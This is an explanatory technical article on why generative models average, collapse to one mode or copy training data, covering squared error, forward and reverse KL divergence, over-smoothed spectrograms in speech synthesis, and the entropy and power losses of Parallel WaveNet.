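# Averaging, Mode Collapse and Copying in Generative Models

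## How a model can learn the average of its data

A generative model is a computer program, now almost always a neural network, that learns from a large collection of examples to produce new ones like them. Speech synthesisers, image generators and chatbots all work this way. In probability terms, the examples are draws from a *distribution*, which is the full range of possible outputs and how likely each one is. Nobody can write down the distribution of all photographs, or of all the ways to say a sentence, so the network approximates it from the examples. It then produces an output by taking a *sample*, which is one output drawn at random according to the network's probabilities.

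*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025), a monograph on one family of generative models, describes the goal as generating samples that are both novel and realistic. The requirement of novelty rules out a program that only replays its training examples, since its output would be perfectly realistic. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, had already written that training any neural network should capture the process that generated the data rather than memorise the data.

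Suppose a tiny data set consists of single numbers, half of them near −1 and half near +1. The numbers in each cluster follow a bell curve centred on −1 or +1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, so almost all of them fall within 0.3 of the centre. Each cluster is a *mode*, a group of likely outputs. Suppose also that the numbers represent the pitch at the end of one particular question, which a speaker either raises (+1) or lowers (−1) and almost never leaves level. The written question is the same every time, but two kinds of output are correct, which makes this a *one-to-many problem*.

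In real tasks, the same input often has several very different possible outputs. *Conditional Generative Models*, a chapter of an online computer-vision textbook, gives the example of colouring in a black-and-white photograph of a T-shirt that comes in either teal or pink. *FlowTime* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes users of short-video apps who either skip a clip at once or watch it to the end, so the same level of interest leads to two very different watch times.

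A model of the two-cluster data can fail in four ways. One is *mode averaging*, or averaging for short, in which the model produces values around 0, which resemble nothing in the data. Another is *mode collapse*, in which it produces only values near +1. Each of these values is good on its own, so the fault shows up only when someone looks at many outputs together and sees that half of the data has no counterpart. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) uses the term for models that keep a few modes and lose the rest, including the worst case, in which a model returns the same sample over and over.

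The other two failures concern particular training examples. A *copy* reproduces one of them, exactly or nearly. If the training numbers included 0.93, 1.08 and −1.04, a model that kept returning exactly 0.93 would be copying. *Memorisation* is the retention of training examples that makes copying possible. A *blend* lies between several training examples or combines parts of them. The midpoint of 0.93 and 1.08 is 1.005, which nobody could tell from a fresh draw. The midpoint of −1.04 and 0.93 is −0.055, which looks like the result of averaging but comes from only two particular examples.

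### Why squared error leads to the average

The simplest way to train a network to output a number is to adjust it until the average squared difference between its output and the correct answer is as small as possible. For the two-cluster data, the output that minimizes this average is 0.

To see why, call a value from the data Y, the average of all such values m, and the network's output c. The difference Y − c equals (Y − m) + (m − c). Squaring it and averaging over the data gives

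E[(Y − c)²] = E[(Y − m)²] + 2(m − c) · E[Y − m] + (m − c)²

where E stands for the average over the data. The middle term vanishes, because deviations from an average cancel out. The first term is the variance of the data, and nothing the network outputs can change it. Only (m − c)² is left, and that reaches zero when c equals m. When the inputs differ, the same argument applies to each input separately, and m becomes the *conditional mean*, the average of all correct outputs for that input. Bishop derived this for neural networks in 1994 and drew the awkward consequence: the average of several correct answers need not be a correct answer.

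The variance here is 1² + 0.1² = 1.01, so a network that always outputs 0 has an average squared error of 1.01. A network that always outputs +1 has an average squared error of 0.01 on the half of the data near +1 and 4.01 on the half near −1, or 2.01 overall. Always outputting 0 therefore gives about half the error, even though only about three in ten million data values lie between −0.5 and +0.5. A program that reproduced the distribution perfectly, drawing a new random value each time, would have an even higher error of 2.02, because the spread of its outputs adds to the spread of the data.

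*From Feed-Forward to Flow* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares two networks that take a few photographs of a scene and produce a view from a new angle. One predicts the view directly, and the other draws a sample. When the photographs left much of the scene uncertain, the sampling network scored 1.7 to 1.8 decibels worse on a standard measure based on squared pixel error, but clearly better on measures of realism. The direct predictor blurred whatever it could not determine, which improved its score on the pixel measure.

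A larger network does not help. In *The conditional-mean barrier*, Chen (2026) used squared error to fit polynomials of rising degree to generated data that follow a wavy line with two equally likely branches, one upper and one lower. Even the ideal prediction could explain only 63% of the variance. A polynomial of degree 9 reached 62%, and going up to degree 30 gained nothing, because the remaining error comes from which branch a point falls on, and that cannot be predicted from the input. The best curve ran between the two branches, where there were no data.

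Averaging does more harm the further apart the correct answers are. *The JEPA Paradox in Language* (2026) makes this argument about networks that learn by predicting the embedding of a hidden part of their input. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents something, with similar things getting similar numbers. If the hidden part is a patch of an image, the candidates often differ only in fine texture, so their average is close to all of them. But quite unrelated phrases may fit a gap in a text, and the average of their embeddings represents none of them.

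If training minimises the absolute difference instead of its square, the best output is a median. Raising the output slightly brings it closer to the values above it and moves it away from the values below it by the same amount, so the total error is lowest when half the values lie on each side. For the two-cluster data this changes almost nothing, since any output in the gap has an average error very close to 1. But if 60% of the values belonged to the cluster at +1, the mean would be 0.2, still in the gap, while the median would be about 0.90, inside the larger cluster. The network would then give a plausible answer, but mode collapse would have replaced averaging, because a single number can represent at most one mode and the network would give the same one every time.

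### Why adding noise does not help

Adding a random input does not stop a network trained with squared error from producing a single fixed output. The network could use a random number Z, independent of the data, to produce different outputs, some near −1 and others near +1, but Chen proved that squared error trains it not to.

The proof applies the decomposition above a second time. Write g(X, Z) for the output of the network given the ordinary input X and the noise Z. The average squared error then splits into three parts:

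- the variance of the correct answers for each input, which no network can change;
- the squared gap between the conditional mean and the network's average output;
- the variance of the network's output as Z changes.

None of the parts can be negative, so the error is smallest when the second and third are both zero. The third is zero only if Z doesn't affect the output. The best network under this rule is therefore the same as before: it returns the conditional mean and doesn't use the noise. On the two-cluster data, a perfect sampler has parts of 1.01, 0 and 1.01, which add up to the earlier figure of 2.02.

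Chen trained a predictor on the two-branch data, with an adjustable amount of noise added to its output. During training, the average variance of that noise fell from 0.64 to 0.0000001.

Wang and colleagues prove that the result extends beyond squared error. For any error measure that compares one output with one correct answer, adding noise that is independent of the answer leaves the set of best outputs unchanged. If several outputs tie for best, the noise can only pick among them. The researchers caution that the theorem describes the best possible network, and real training may not reach that optimum. In one of their tests, feeding noise to a direct predictor improved its guesses for camera positions far from the photographs, even though the theoretical optimum had not changed.

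A training objective that compares distributions does help. *Conditional Independence Testing for Random Objects via Generative Models* (2026) also uses a network with a noise input, but trains it on a distance between the distribution of its outputs and the distribution of the data. That distance is zero only when the two distributions match, so spread in the output now lowers the error if it matches the spread in the data. For the same reason, a network that produces its output in one step does not necessarily vary too little. *Intrinsic Distribution Matching* (2026) proves that conditional-mean predictions never vary more than the data do, and explicitly warns against extending this result to one-step generators in general.

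Chen's other experiment goes beyond toy examples. It uses the two-scale Lorenz–96 system, a set of equations in which a few slow variables interact with many fast ones. Chen replaced the effect of the fast variables with its conditional mean. Each slow variable still varied about as much as before, but the variance of their combined energy dropped to 4.6% of its true value. Chen then kept the mean and used a distributional objective to learn a random spread around it. Even this crude repair, with one bell curve for each input, raised the variance to 53% of its true value.

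### Fitting one bell curve to two clusters

Comparing distributions raises a question that comparing numbers does not, namely how to measure the mismatch. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. At any value x, take the probability density of the data, p(x), and that of the model, q(x), and look at the logarithm of their ratio. The divergence is an average of that logarithm, and it comes in two directions:

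- *forward KL* averages ln(p/q) over values drawn from the data;
- *reverse KL* averages ln(q/p) over values drawn from the model.

Forward and reverse KL are both zero when the model matches the data exactly and positive otherwise. Forward KL is much more common in training because minimising it amounts to maximum likelihood, the standard practice of adjusting a model to make the training examples as probable as possible.

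If the model is a single bell curve, it cannot match two clusters, whatever its position and width. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (Zhang, Bird and colleagues, 2019) gives the bell curve with the lowest forward KL, which has the same mean and variance as the data. Here its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1.005 (the square root of 1.01). The alternative is a narrow curve that sits exactly on the cluster at +1 and leaves out the other cluster.

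| Model | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Wide curve: centre 0, standard deviation 1.005 | 1.61 | 18.2 |
| Narrow curve: centre +1, standard deviation 0.1 | 99.3 | 0.69 |

For the wide curve, forward KL is ln(1.005/0.1) − ln 2 = 2.31 − 0.69 = 1.61. The first term is there because the model is about ten times as wide as a cluster, and we subtract ln 2 because the data are split between two clusters. Reverse KL depends on the average squared distance from the wide curve's outputs to the nearest cluster centre, which is 0.406. Dividing this by 2 × 0.1² gives 20.3, and subtracting 2.1 for the widths and the cluster weights gives a reverse KL of 18.2.

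For the narrow curve, half of the data lie in the cluster at −1, 20 standard deviations from the model's centre. Each value there contributes about 20²/2 = 200, so averaging over all the data gives a forward KL of 100 − ln 2, or about 99.3. Reverse KL averages over the model's own outputs, which all fall in the cluster at +1. The model's density there is twice that of the data, so reverse KL is ln 2, or about 0.69.

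So forward KL is much lower for the wide curve, while reverse KL is lower for the narrow one. Forward KL heavily penalizes a model for giving almost no probability to values that the data contain, and penalizes it much less for producing values that the data never contain. *TMPO* (2026) explains that the first penalty grows without limit as the model's probability for such a value goes to zero. The wide curve has a forward KL of only 1.61, even though 38% of its outputs fall between −0.5 and +0.5, where there are almost no data. This is a slightly different form of averaging, in which the model produces a spread of outputs but the most likely one is 0.

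Reverse KL has the opposite weakness, because a cluster in which the model produces nothing never enters the average. *CoDMD* (2026) gives an exact formula for clusters that do not overlap. The reverse KL of a model that covers only one of them equals its mismatch with that cluster minus the logarithm of that cluster's share of the data. With a half share, this gives the 0.69 above. If one cluster held 90% of the data, reverse KL would be only 0.11 for a model that settled on it and 2.30 for a model that settled on the other, so minimizing reverse KL drops the rarer kind of output. With equal shares, the choice is arbitrary. In the same experiment from *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025), reverse KL has two separate low points, one on each cluster, and in such a case the starting position determines which one training finds.

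Forward and reverse KL give different results here only because one bell curve is too simple for the data. Bishop proposed a network that outputs the centres, widths and weights of several bell curves. With two curves, the model can match the two clusters and bring both divergences to zero. Zhang and colleagues trained a flexible network by reverse KL on seven clusters in a ring, and it covered all seven, though they had to blur the data early in training so that distant clusters had some effect on the model. Goodfellow's *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) discusses generative adversarial networks, in which one network learns to produce outputs that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. These often cover fewer modes than they have room for, even when their training approximates forward KL. Reverse KL does not favour fewer modes as such, so Goodfellow attributed this kind of collapse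 to a defect in the training procedure.

A model with enough capacity can fail by copying its training data. Maximum likelihood minimizes forward KL against the training examples, because forward KL against the true distribution can't be computed. The optimum is a model that puts a spike of probability on each example, and such a model can only generate copies.

### A sound model and a bad way of drawing from it

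The failures described so far come from training, mostly from the objective but, for adversarial networks, from the training procedure. A model that has learned the right distribution can still give poor outputs because of the sampling method.

A network can divide the number line into small bins and output a probability for each. If it is trained well on the two clusters, it assigns about half of the probability to bins near −1 and half to bins near +1. Sampling bins according to these probabilities gives outputs distributed like the data. Reporting the mean of this distribution gives about 0. Always choosing the most likely bin gives the same value every time, and a chance imbalance of 51 to 49 is enough to determine which cluster that value comes from. The same trained network can therefore match the data, average it or collapse to one value, depending on how the output is chosen from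 its probabilities.

The T-shirt example shows that the two kinds of fault can occur together. If a network predicts colour probabilities separately for each pixel, the probability of teal may vary between 49% and 51% across the shirt, and choosing the likelier colour for each pixel produces a patchwork of teal and pink. Drawing colours at random would not fix this, because each pixel's colour would still be chosen independently. The model itself does not capture that neighbouring pixels share a colour.

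Wang and colleagues give the clearest example of averaging caused only by how outputs are drawn from a model. Their data form eight clusters around a circle, and the network receives a hint, of adjustable reliability, about which cluster is correct. It starts from noise and moves towards an answer in steps, at each step predicting the average of the answers still compatible with its current position. With a fairly unreliable hint, generating in a single step gave outputs inside the circle, far from every cluster, and repeated draws with the same hint had a spread of only 0.002, against 3.81 for an exact sampler. With 15 steps, the same trained network put its outputs in the clusters, with a spread of 3.57, though many were in the wrong cluster because the hint was unreliable.

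This distinction affects which repairs can work. Changing the number of steps or the *temperature*, a setting in language models that flattens or sharpens the probabilities before each draw, takes no retraining. But if training has already left the alternatives with little probability, a new sampling rule can do little to restore them. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) gives roughly this explanation for why the usual sampling rules for language models so often fail to bring back meaningful variety. It traces the limit to calibration, meaning the probabilities themselves, and raising the temperature to compensate can make the text incoherent.

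## Speech synthesis that blurs the sound

Many text-to-speech systems work in two stages. An *acoustic model* converts the text, usually written as phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language), into a *mel-spectrogram*, and a second network, the *vocoder*, converts that into a sound wave. Averaging happens mainly in the first stage and makes the voice sound muffled or metallic.

A mel-spectrogram is a grid of numbers. Each column stands for a moment in time, each row for a band of frequencies, and each number gives the strength of the sound there on a logarithmic scale. The bands get wider towards high frequencies because human hearing distinguishes low pitches more finely than high ones. The system in *Arabic TTS with FastPitch* (Nippert, 2025) uses 80 bands and about 86 columns per second, so a three-second sentence takes about 20,600 numbers. When the grid is drawn as an image, a vowel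 appears as a stack of thin horizontal lines, one at the pitch of the voice and the others at its multiples, and an "s" appears as a speckled patch near the top.

No two readings of a sentence give the same grid. *Readme for REHASP 0.5* (Henter, Merritt and colleagues, 2014) describes a corpus in which one talker reads each of 30 sentences 40 times, so that researchers can study how natural speech varies. When a speaker raises the pitch slightly, all the lines move upward, so a cell that lies on a line in one reading can lie between two lines in another. The text does not specify which reading to produce, so speech synthesis is a one-to-many problem in thousands of cells at once.

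### Statistical synthesis and global variance

In the early 2000s, some systems joined snippets of recorded speech. This kept the natural sound but left audible joins, and it required a very large and consistent set of recordings. Other systems generated speech from statistics of the recordings. *Speech Parameter Generation Algorithm Considering Global Variance for HMM-Based Speech Synthesis* (Toda and Tokuda, 2005) reports that these statistical voices were smooth and worked better with small data sets, but sounded muffled because the processing removed complex characteristics of speech.

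Their own system used a hidden Markov model, which describes speech as a series of states, each with a bell curve for every acoustic feature. To synthesise a sentence, the system chose the most probable path of each feature over time, taking the feature's usual rate of change into account. The most probable value of a bell curve is its mean, so the path ran smoothly from one average to the next.

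Toda and Tokuda measured the lost movement by the *global variance*. For a feature with the values c₁ to c_T over an utterance and the mean c̄, it is

v = (1/T) · Σ (c_t − c̄)²

A path that stays close to its mean has a low global variance. The researchers fitted a bell curve to the global variances of real utterances, then looked for a path that was probable under the hidden Markov model and whose global variance was probable under the bell curve. The algorithm took the old path, stretched it until its global variance equalled the average for real utterances, and then improved it in small steps.

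Seven Japanese listeners rated the results for four voices. Correcting the spectrum helped greatly, but correcting the pitch helped only slightly. The researchers suspected that automatic pitch tracking, which often reported half or double the true pitch, had made the training variances too large. The journal version, *A Speech Parameter Generation Algorithm Considering Global Variance for HMM-Based Speech Synthesis* (Toda and Tokuda, 2007), also reports large gains in naturalness.

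Global variance gives the path a natural amount of movement but does not remove the cause of the problem. The algorithm still returns one fixed path per sentence, and that path may not resemble any actual reading of the sentence.

### Evidence that the data have several modes

The blur came back when neural networks replaced hidden Markov models. Ren, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Over-Smoothness in Text to Speech*, looked for its cause in LJSpeech, about 24 hours of recordings of one English speaker. They plotted how often each value occurs in a given frequency band across all the spectrogram columns for a given phoneme. Many of these histograms had several peaks, especially in the high bands. Neighbouring cells were also strongly correlated, so a model cannot generate their values independently.

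These histograms probably overstate the ambiguity. They pool examples of a phoneme from thousands of different sentences, while the network receives the whole sentence and can predict part of the variation from it. Kögel, Nguyen and Cardinaux (2023), in *Towards Robust FastSpeech 2 by Modelling Residual Multimodality*, repeated the analysis with the speaker, pitch and energy held within narrow ranges and still found several peaks. But their histograms also pool different sentences, so the output of trained models, and which changes improve it, are better evidence.

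### The baseline and the sharpness measure

Ren and colleagues' baseline was FastSpeech, a network that predicts how many columns each phoneme should last, stretches its internal representation of the text accordingly, and generates all columns at once. They trained it on absolute error, so the best value for each cell is the median of its possible values. If a harmonic line passes through a cell in 30% of the readings, the median is at the background level and the line vanishes from that cell. If the line could fall in any of several neighbouring cells, it may vanish from all of them.

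To measure the damage, the researchers borrowed a test for out-of-focus photographs, the *variance of the Laplacian*. It takes three steps:

1. For each cell, multiply its value by four, subtract the values of the four cells next to it, and divide by six.
2. Drop the minus signs.
3. Calculate how much the results vary across the whole grid.

The first step gives zero wherever the picture is flat or slopes evenly, and a large number on a thin line or a sharp edge. For example, on a horizontal line of strength 3 against a background of 1, it gives (12 − 3 − 3 − 1 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Averaging this picture with another reading whose line lies two bands higher produces two lines of strength 2, and the first step gives only 0.33 on each. Over a column of 80 bands, the final measure falls by 43%. Averaging more readings would lower it further.

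Real speech scored 0.367 and the baseline 0.072, about a fifth as much. In the listening test, 20 native English speakers rated the naturalness of 30 samples from 1 to 5. Every synthetic voice went through the same vocoder, which alone lowered the score of real speech from 4.18 to 3.90, so 3.90 is the practical ceiling for the models.

| Spectrogram from | Listener score | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|
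| Real speech, through the vocoder | 3.90 | 0.367 |
| Baseline, absolute error | 3.64 | 0.072 |
| One band after another | 3.80 | 0.175 |
| One column after another | 3.81 | 0.186 |
| Pitch, duration and energy supplied (FastSpeech 2) | 3.83 | 0.184 |
| Structural similarity instead of absolute error | 3.68 | 0.201 |
| Mixture of five curves per cell | 3.72 | 0.296 |
| Adversarial training | 3.76 | 0.326 |
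| Flow-based model (Glow) | 3.78 | 0.310 |

### Giving the model more information

One remedy is to reduce the number of correct answers at each step. An autoregressive model generates the spectrogram one column at a time, using the earlier columns as input. Once the first columns of a vowel have fixed the height of its lines, the next column is much easier to predict. The same idea works from one frequency band to the next. Both versions raised the listener score by about 0.16, but they are slow because each step needs the output of the one before.

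FastSpeech 2 keeps the baseline's speed and gives the model the pitch, duration and energy of the speech as extra input. In training, these values come from the recordings. For a new sentence, small additional networks predict them, which is also a one-to-many problem.

Nippert's study found this averaging in FastPitch, a related model whose predictors learn by squared error. On the test sentences, predicted pitch had a standard deviation of 12.4 Hz, compared with 17.2 Hz in the recordings. Predicted phoneme lengths had a standard deviation of 2.33 spectrogram columns, compared with 3.44 for the lengths measured by a separate alignment network. Supplying pitch and duration therefore sharpens the spectrogram but moves some of the averaging into the melody and rhythm. Flat prosody is still a problem in recent systems.

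### Training the model to represent several answers

The other remedy changes the training objective so that the model can represent more than one answer. Ren and colleagues tested three such objectives, along with structural similarity, an image-quality measure that compares small windows instead of single cells. Structural similarity still trains the model to give a single answer, and it helped least.

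The simplest of the three is a mixture, similar to Bishop's proposal. For each cell, the network outputs five peaked curves and their weights. The system picks one curve at random according to the weights and draws a value from it. This requires only a new output layer and a new loss, but the system draws each cell independently, even though neighbouring cells in real speech depend on each other.

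Adversarial training uses extra networks, here three, to judge whether clips of a spectrogram look real. Ren and colleagues found it unstable and hard to tune. Sheng and Pavlovskiy (2018), in *Reducing over-smoothness in speech synthesis using Generative Adversarial Networks*, had already used the method to sharpen the blurred spectrograms of Tacotron 2, an autoregressive system, by treating them as grey-scale images. They showed sharper spectrograms but reported no listening scores.

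A flow-based model learns a reversible transformation between random noise and spectrograms, so it can represent both several modes and the links between cells. Reversibility restricts the network's design, so the network has to be larger. The version that Ren and colleagues trained had 43 million parameters, compared with 26 million for the other models, and needed 480,000 training steps instead of 160,000.

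The two measures rank the remedies differently. Models with more information reached only about half the sharpness of real speech, but listeners rated them 3.80 to 3.83. The mixture, adversarial and flow-based models reached 81% to 89% of real sharpness, and listeners rated them 3.72 to 3.78. With margins of error of 0.08 to 0.10, the difference in ratings is too small to show which group is better, but the results do show that a sharper spectrogram does not always sound better.

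The remedies also work together. In another listening session, FastSpeech 2 scored 3.81 on its own, 3.90 with the mixture and 3.92 with the flow, against a ceiling of 4.00. These gains are about the size of the 0.10 margin of error, but sharpness rose clearly, from 0.184 to more than 0.3.

The benefit was clearer on recordings of 247 speakers, where the data vary more. Listeners gave the baseline a score of 2.96. Adding the flow alone raised sharpness from 0.050 to 0.232 but barely changed the listener score, which was 2.94. When the models were also given pitch, duration and energy, the flow-based model scored 3.30 and the adversarial one 3.35, against a ceiling of 3.67. Ren and colleagues explain that a flow of this size cannot represent such a varied distribution without the extra input.

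Ren and colleagues also checked whether the outputs have as many peaks as real speech, using Hartigan's dip test, which measures how far a histogram departs from a single peak. Real speech scored 0.049, the baseline 0.064 and FastSpeech 2 0.060. Adversarial training moved FastSpeech 2 to 0.054, while the mixture left it at 0.060. They take a lower score to mean more peaks, the reverse of the usual reading, so only the distance from real speech is safe to interpret.

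### Does the blur itself cause the bad sound?

Some other weakness of the model could cause both a blurred spectrogram and a poor voice, so Kögel and colleagues ran a test without an acoustic model. They took spectrograms of real speech, blurred one copy and sharpened another, and ran all versions through seven vocoder set-ups. The blurred copies had a sharpness of about 0.07, the same as the FastSpeech baseline.

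With the HiFi-GAN vocoder and the LJSpeech voice, an automatic measure of perceived quality, which runs from about 1 to 4.6, fell by 1.48 points for unmodified spectrograms, 1.86 for sharpened ones and 2.55 for blurred ones. Blurring made the audio sound metallic, and excessive sharpening added a bubbling sound. After retraining on blurred spectrograms, the vocoder handled blurred spectrograms better but real ones worse.

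Kögel and colleagues then replaced the squared error in FastSpeech 2 with a mixture of bell curves they designed. Each curve covers three neighbouring cells of the spectrogram, so the model can learn how they vary jointly. In a test with nineteen listeners, the score rose from 3.54 to 3.72 for the LJSpeech voice and from 3.23 to 3.41 for a more expressive set of 904 speakers. The new model has 4% more parameters than the original and runs 0.8% slower.

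Most of this gain did not depend on having several modes. A version with only one bell curve per group of cells scored 3.69 and 3.39. Drawing random values with a realistic spread, instead of always returning the mean, seems to have mattered more than the number of modes.

The mixture's output was also sharper than real speech on the expressive set, at 0.63 against 0.41, because the random draws added noise. Drawing each value consistently with the previous column reduced the sharpness to 0.55, but the listening test did not include that version.

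### The FastPitch measure of over-smoothing

Nippert trained FastPitch on three and a half hours of Arabic from one male speaker and developed a more specific way to measure the blur. The measure is based on an argument about which details squared error removes.

A Fourier transform splits the 80 values in a column into waves, from broad humps to ripples that change from one band to the next. Each wave has a size and a position. If S is the real size, Ŝ the predicted size and Δ the difference in position expressed as an angle, the wave contributes

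Ŝ² + S² − 2·Ŝ·S·cos Δ

to the squared error. When the model cannot predict the position, the cosine averages to zero, and the error is smallest at Ŝ = 0. The best prediction then leaves the wave out entirely, even if its size is the same in every recording. Fine ripples are the hardest to place, so they disappear first.

The main measure, the *high-quefrency energy ratio*, is the share of a column's power in waves that complete at least ten cycles across the 80 bands. It was 13.9% in the real test recordings. Three other measures give the rate at which power falls off towards finer waves, the average wave number, and the wave number below which 95% of the power lies. Two female voices from another synthesiser had ratios of 24% and 26%, because a higher pitch shifts power towards finer waves. A low ratio is therefore evidence of blur only when the voices compared are the same.

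With squared error, the average error in this ratio was 13.3 percentage points after one pass through the training data, nearly as large as the real ratio. It fell to 5.8 points after about 1,000 passes. The squared error on the test sentences was lowest after 40 passes and then rose slightly, so a developer who stopped training at 40 passes would have kept a blurrier model. Nippert attributes the later progress to the network gradually memorising fine detail, not to a real increase in variety.

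Adding a small adversarial network substantially reduced all four over-smoothing errors, and the reduction came early in training. The cell-by-cell error rose slightly, as expected when a model produces sharp detail that doesn't line up exactly with the recording. Pitch accuracy stayed about the same. The extra network is needed only during training. Nippert presents the comparison as curves over training and ran no listening test, so the study shows that the spectrograms became sharper but not how much better the speech sounds.

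### Small models and newer decoders

The idea behind global variance has returned in models small enough for a microcontroller. In *GrainSpeech*, Liang and Gao (2026) trained a network of 265,000 parameters on absolute error plus terms that reward local variation. UTMOS, a program that predicts listener scores, rated the speech 3.80 with absolute error alone and 3.92 with structural similarity added.

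Adding a term from image processing that matches the local variance of edges restored the fine texture but produced visible breaks across the spectrogram, and the score dropped to 2.77. A version redesigned for spectrograms, which compares relative variances in small overlapping windows, scored 4.09, against 4.37 for real speech. The data contain only one voice, and no people rated the results.

Larger systems have mostly stopped predicting spectrograms directly. As Xie, Ren and colleagues (2026) describe in *X-Pred MeanFlow for Streaming Token-to-Mel Speech Decoding*, a language model now often generates discrete speech tokens, and a separate decoder turns them into a mel-spectrogram by starting from noise and refining it in steps. The smaller of their two decoders scored 3.19 on UTMOS after two steps, 3.31 after three and 3.46 after ten.

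The starting noise contains no information about the output, so the best first prediction is still the mean of all spectrograms that fit the tokens and the sample of the target voice. Lee and Choi (2026), in *Guidance at Pure Noise Erodes Speaker Similarity*, found that this causes a different fault in fast systems. These decoders usually apply *guidance*, which exaggerates the difference between predictions made with and without the tokens and voice sample. In the first step, guidance pushes every output past the mean by nearly the same amount, so the outputs stay as varied but drift towards another voice.

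The size of the shift depends on the length of the first step, which covers 1% of the path when the CosyVoice 2 decoder takes ten steps and 29% when it takes two. Going from ten steps to two lowered the similarity to the target speaker by 5.8 points, to 68.5 on a 100-point scale, but the words stayed equally intelligible. Turning guidance off for only the first step raised the similarity to 73.7.

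## WaveNet and Parallel WaveNet

Averaging damages a sound wave even more than a spectrogram, because two waves that swing in opposite directions cancel out to silence. A digital recording is a list of amplitudes, the heights of the wave at successive instants, and speech needs at least 16,000 of them per second. *WaveNet* (van den Oord, Dieleman and colleagues, 2016) presented a Google DeepMind network that generates the amplitudes one at a time, drawing each at random instead of computing an average.

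WaveNet is an autoregressive model, so it splits the probability of a recording into a chain of predictions:

p(x₁, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1})

Each factor is the probability of one amplitude given the earlier ones. For text-to-speech, the network also receives the phonemes and their timing. The best version adds a pitch curve from a separate model.

Audio files usually store each amplitude as one of 65,536 levels, too many for the network to give each its own probability. The researchers reduced them to 256 with the μ-law, a formula that spaces the levels closely near zero and widely at loud amplitudes. About 59% of the 256 levels cover amplitudes below a tenth of the maximum. For each new amplitude the network outputs 256 probabilities, and training adjusts them to make the amplitudes in real recordings as probable as possible. The program draws one level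 according to these probabilities, adds it to the wave and feeds it back in for the next prediction. Bishop's mixture of curves would also have allowed several peaks, but separate probabilities assume nothing about the shape of the distribution. The team had also found in earlier work on images that separate probabilities tend to work better.

### Drawing a value or taking the average

In a simplified example with three levels, −1, 0 and +1, instead of 256, a tone is about to start. The wave can swing up or down first, so the network gives −1 a probability of 48%, 0 a probability of 4% and +1 a probability of 48%. A draw gives +1 or −1 in 96% of cases. The next prediction depends on this draw. After +1, it puts most of the probability on −1, because a wave that has gone up comes down again. The result is a proper wave, and starting with −1 gives its mirror image, which is also a proper wave.

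If the program outputs the expected value instead, it outputs −0.48 + 0 + 0.48 = 0, which is right in only 4% of cases. The network then receives 0 as the latest amplitude. If its next prediction is also balanced between up and down, the expected value is 0 again, and the tone never starts. A hiss such as an "s" disappears in the same way, because the amplitudes of noise scatter around zero.

American English listeners rated WaveNet's naturalness at 4.21 out of 5, compared with 3.86 for a system that joined recorded snippets, 3.67 for a statistical system and 4.55 for real speech. In Mandarin, WaveNet scored 4.08 and real speech 4.21. Even with random draws, WaveNet sometimes stressed the wrong words when it was not given the separate pitch curve, probably because each prediction used only the last 240 milliseconds of sound.

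### A slow teacher and a fast student

During training, the network can predict all the amplitudes of a recording in parallel because they are already known, but during generation it must draw each amplitude before predicting the next. In *Parallel WaveNet* (van den Oord, Li and colleagues, 2017), an improved WaveNet produced 172 amplitudes per second on a graphics processor, so one second of speech at 24,000 amplitudes per second took about 140 seconds to generate.

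The researchers therefore trained a second network, the *student*, to imitate the finished WaveNet, the *teacher*. This kind of training is called *distillation*. The student starts from a list of random numbers z, one for each amplitude, and computes

x_t = z_t · s(z₁, …, z_{t−1}) + μ(z₁, …, z_{t−1})

where s and μ are outputs of the network that set the spread and the centre of each amplitude. The formula uses earlier random numbers but no earlier amplitudes. Since all the random numbers exist from the start, the student can compute every amplitude at once.

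To find the probability of an existing recording, the student has to recover the random numbers behind it one after another. This is slow, so training the student directly on recordings by maximum likelihood, and so by forward KL, was impractical. Reverse KL only requires the student to generate a wave, which it does quickly, and the teacher to score the finished wave, which it can do in parallel.

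### Cross-entropy minus entropy

Van den Oord and colleagues wrote the reverse KL between the student's distribution P_S and the teacher's distribution P_T as

KL(P_S ‖ P_T) = H(P_S, P_T) − H(P_S)

where

H(P_S, P_T) = −E[ln p_T(x)]  and  H(P_S) = −E[ln p_S(x)]

and both averages run over waves x that the student produces. The first term, the *cross-entropy*, is low when the teacher gives the student's waves a high probability. The second term is the *entropy* of the student, a measure of how spread out its outputs are. Training minimises the difference, so it rewards waves that the teacher rates as probable and also rewards variety among them.

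Without the entropy term, the student would learn to produce the single most probable wave. The researchers report that this wave is almost completely silent, even when the teacher is given the text. They use white noise as an example, where every amplitude follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The most probable value at each instant is 0, so the most probable recording of white noise is silent.

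The entropy term corrects this exactly. Suppose the student produces bell-shaped noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. For each amplitude, the cross-entropy is 0.92 + σ²/2 and the entropy is 1.42 + ln σ. The cross-entropy alone is lowest at σ = 0, which is silence. The difference between the two,

σ²/2 − ln σ − 0.5

grows without limit as σ approaches 0 and reaches its minimum, zero, at σ = 1, where the student's hiss is as loud as the original.

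### Whispering and the power loss

The entropy term rules out silence, but van den Oord and colleagues found that the student could instead collapse to whispering, which they describe as a high-entropy mode of the teacher. A whisper has high entropy because the vocal folds do not vibrate and the sound is mostly breath noise, which makes each amplitude hard to predict from the ones before it.

A rough calculation suggests that reverse KL does little to prevent this. Suppose the teacher gives whispered readings a total probability of one in a thousand. As the first section explained, a model that covers only one mode incurs a penalty of minus the logarithm of that mode's share, here 6.9. This penalty applies once per recording, whatever its length. A one-second recording has 24,000 amplitudes, so if the student could match a whisper better than a normal voice by only 0.001 per amplitude, it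 would gain 24, which outweighs the penalty. A whisper may well be easier to match for a student that shapes random noise into sound.

The researchers therefore added a *power loss*:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖²

Here x is the student's waveform, y is a real recording of the same text, and φ gives the power at each frequency in short stretches of sound. A whisper lacks the strong harmonics of voiced speech, so its power loss is high.

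This is a squared error, which usually leads to averages, but it compares power rather than amplitudes, so it doesn't determine whether the wave swings up or down at a given instant. Averaging the power over time before the comparison made little difference, so the loss mainly ensures that each frequency has the right amount of power overall.

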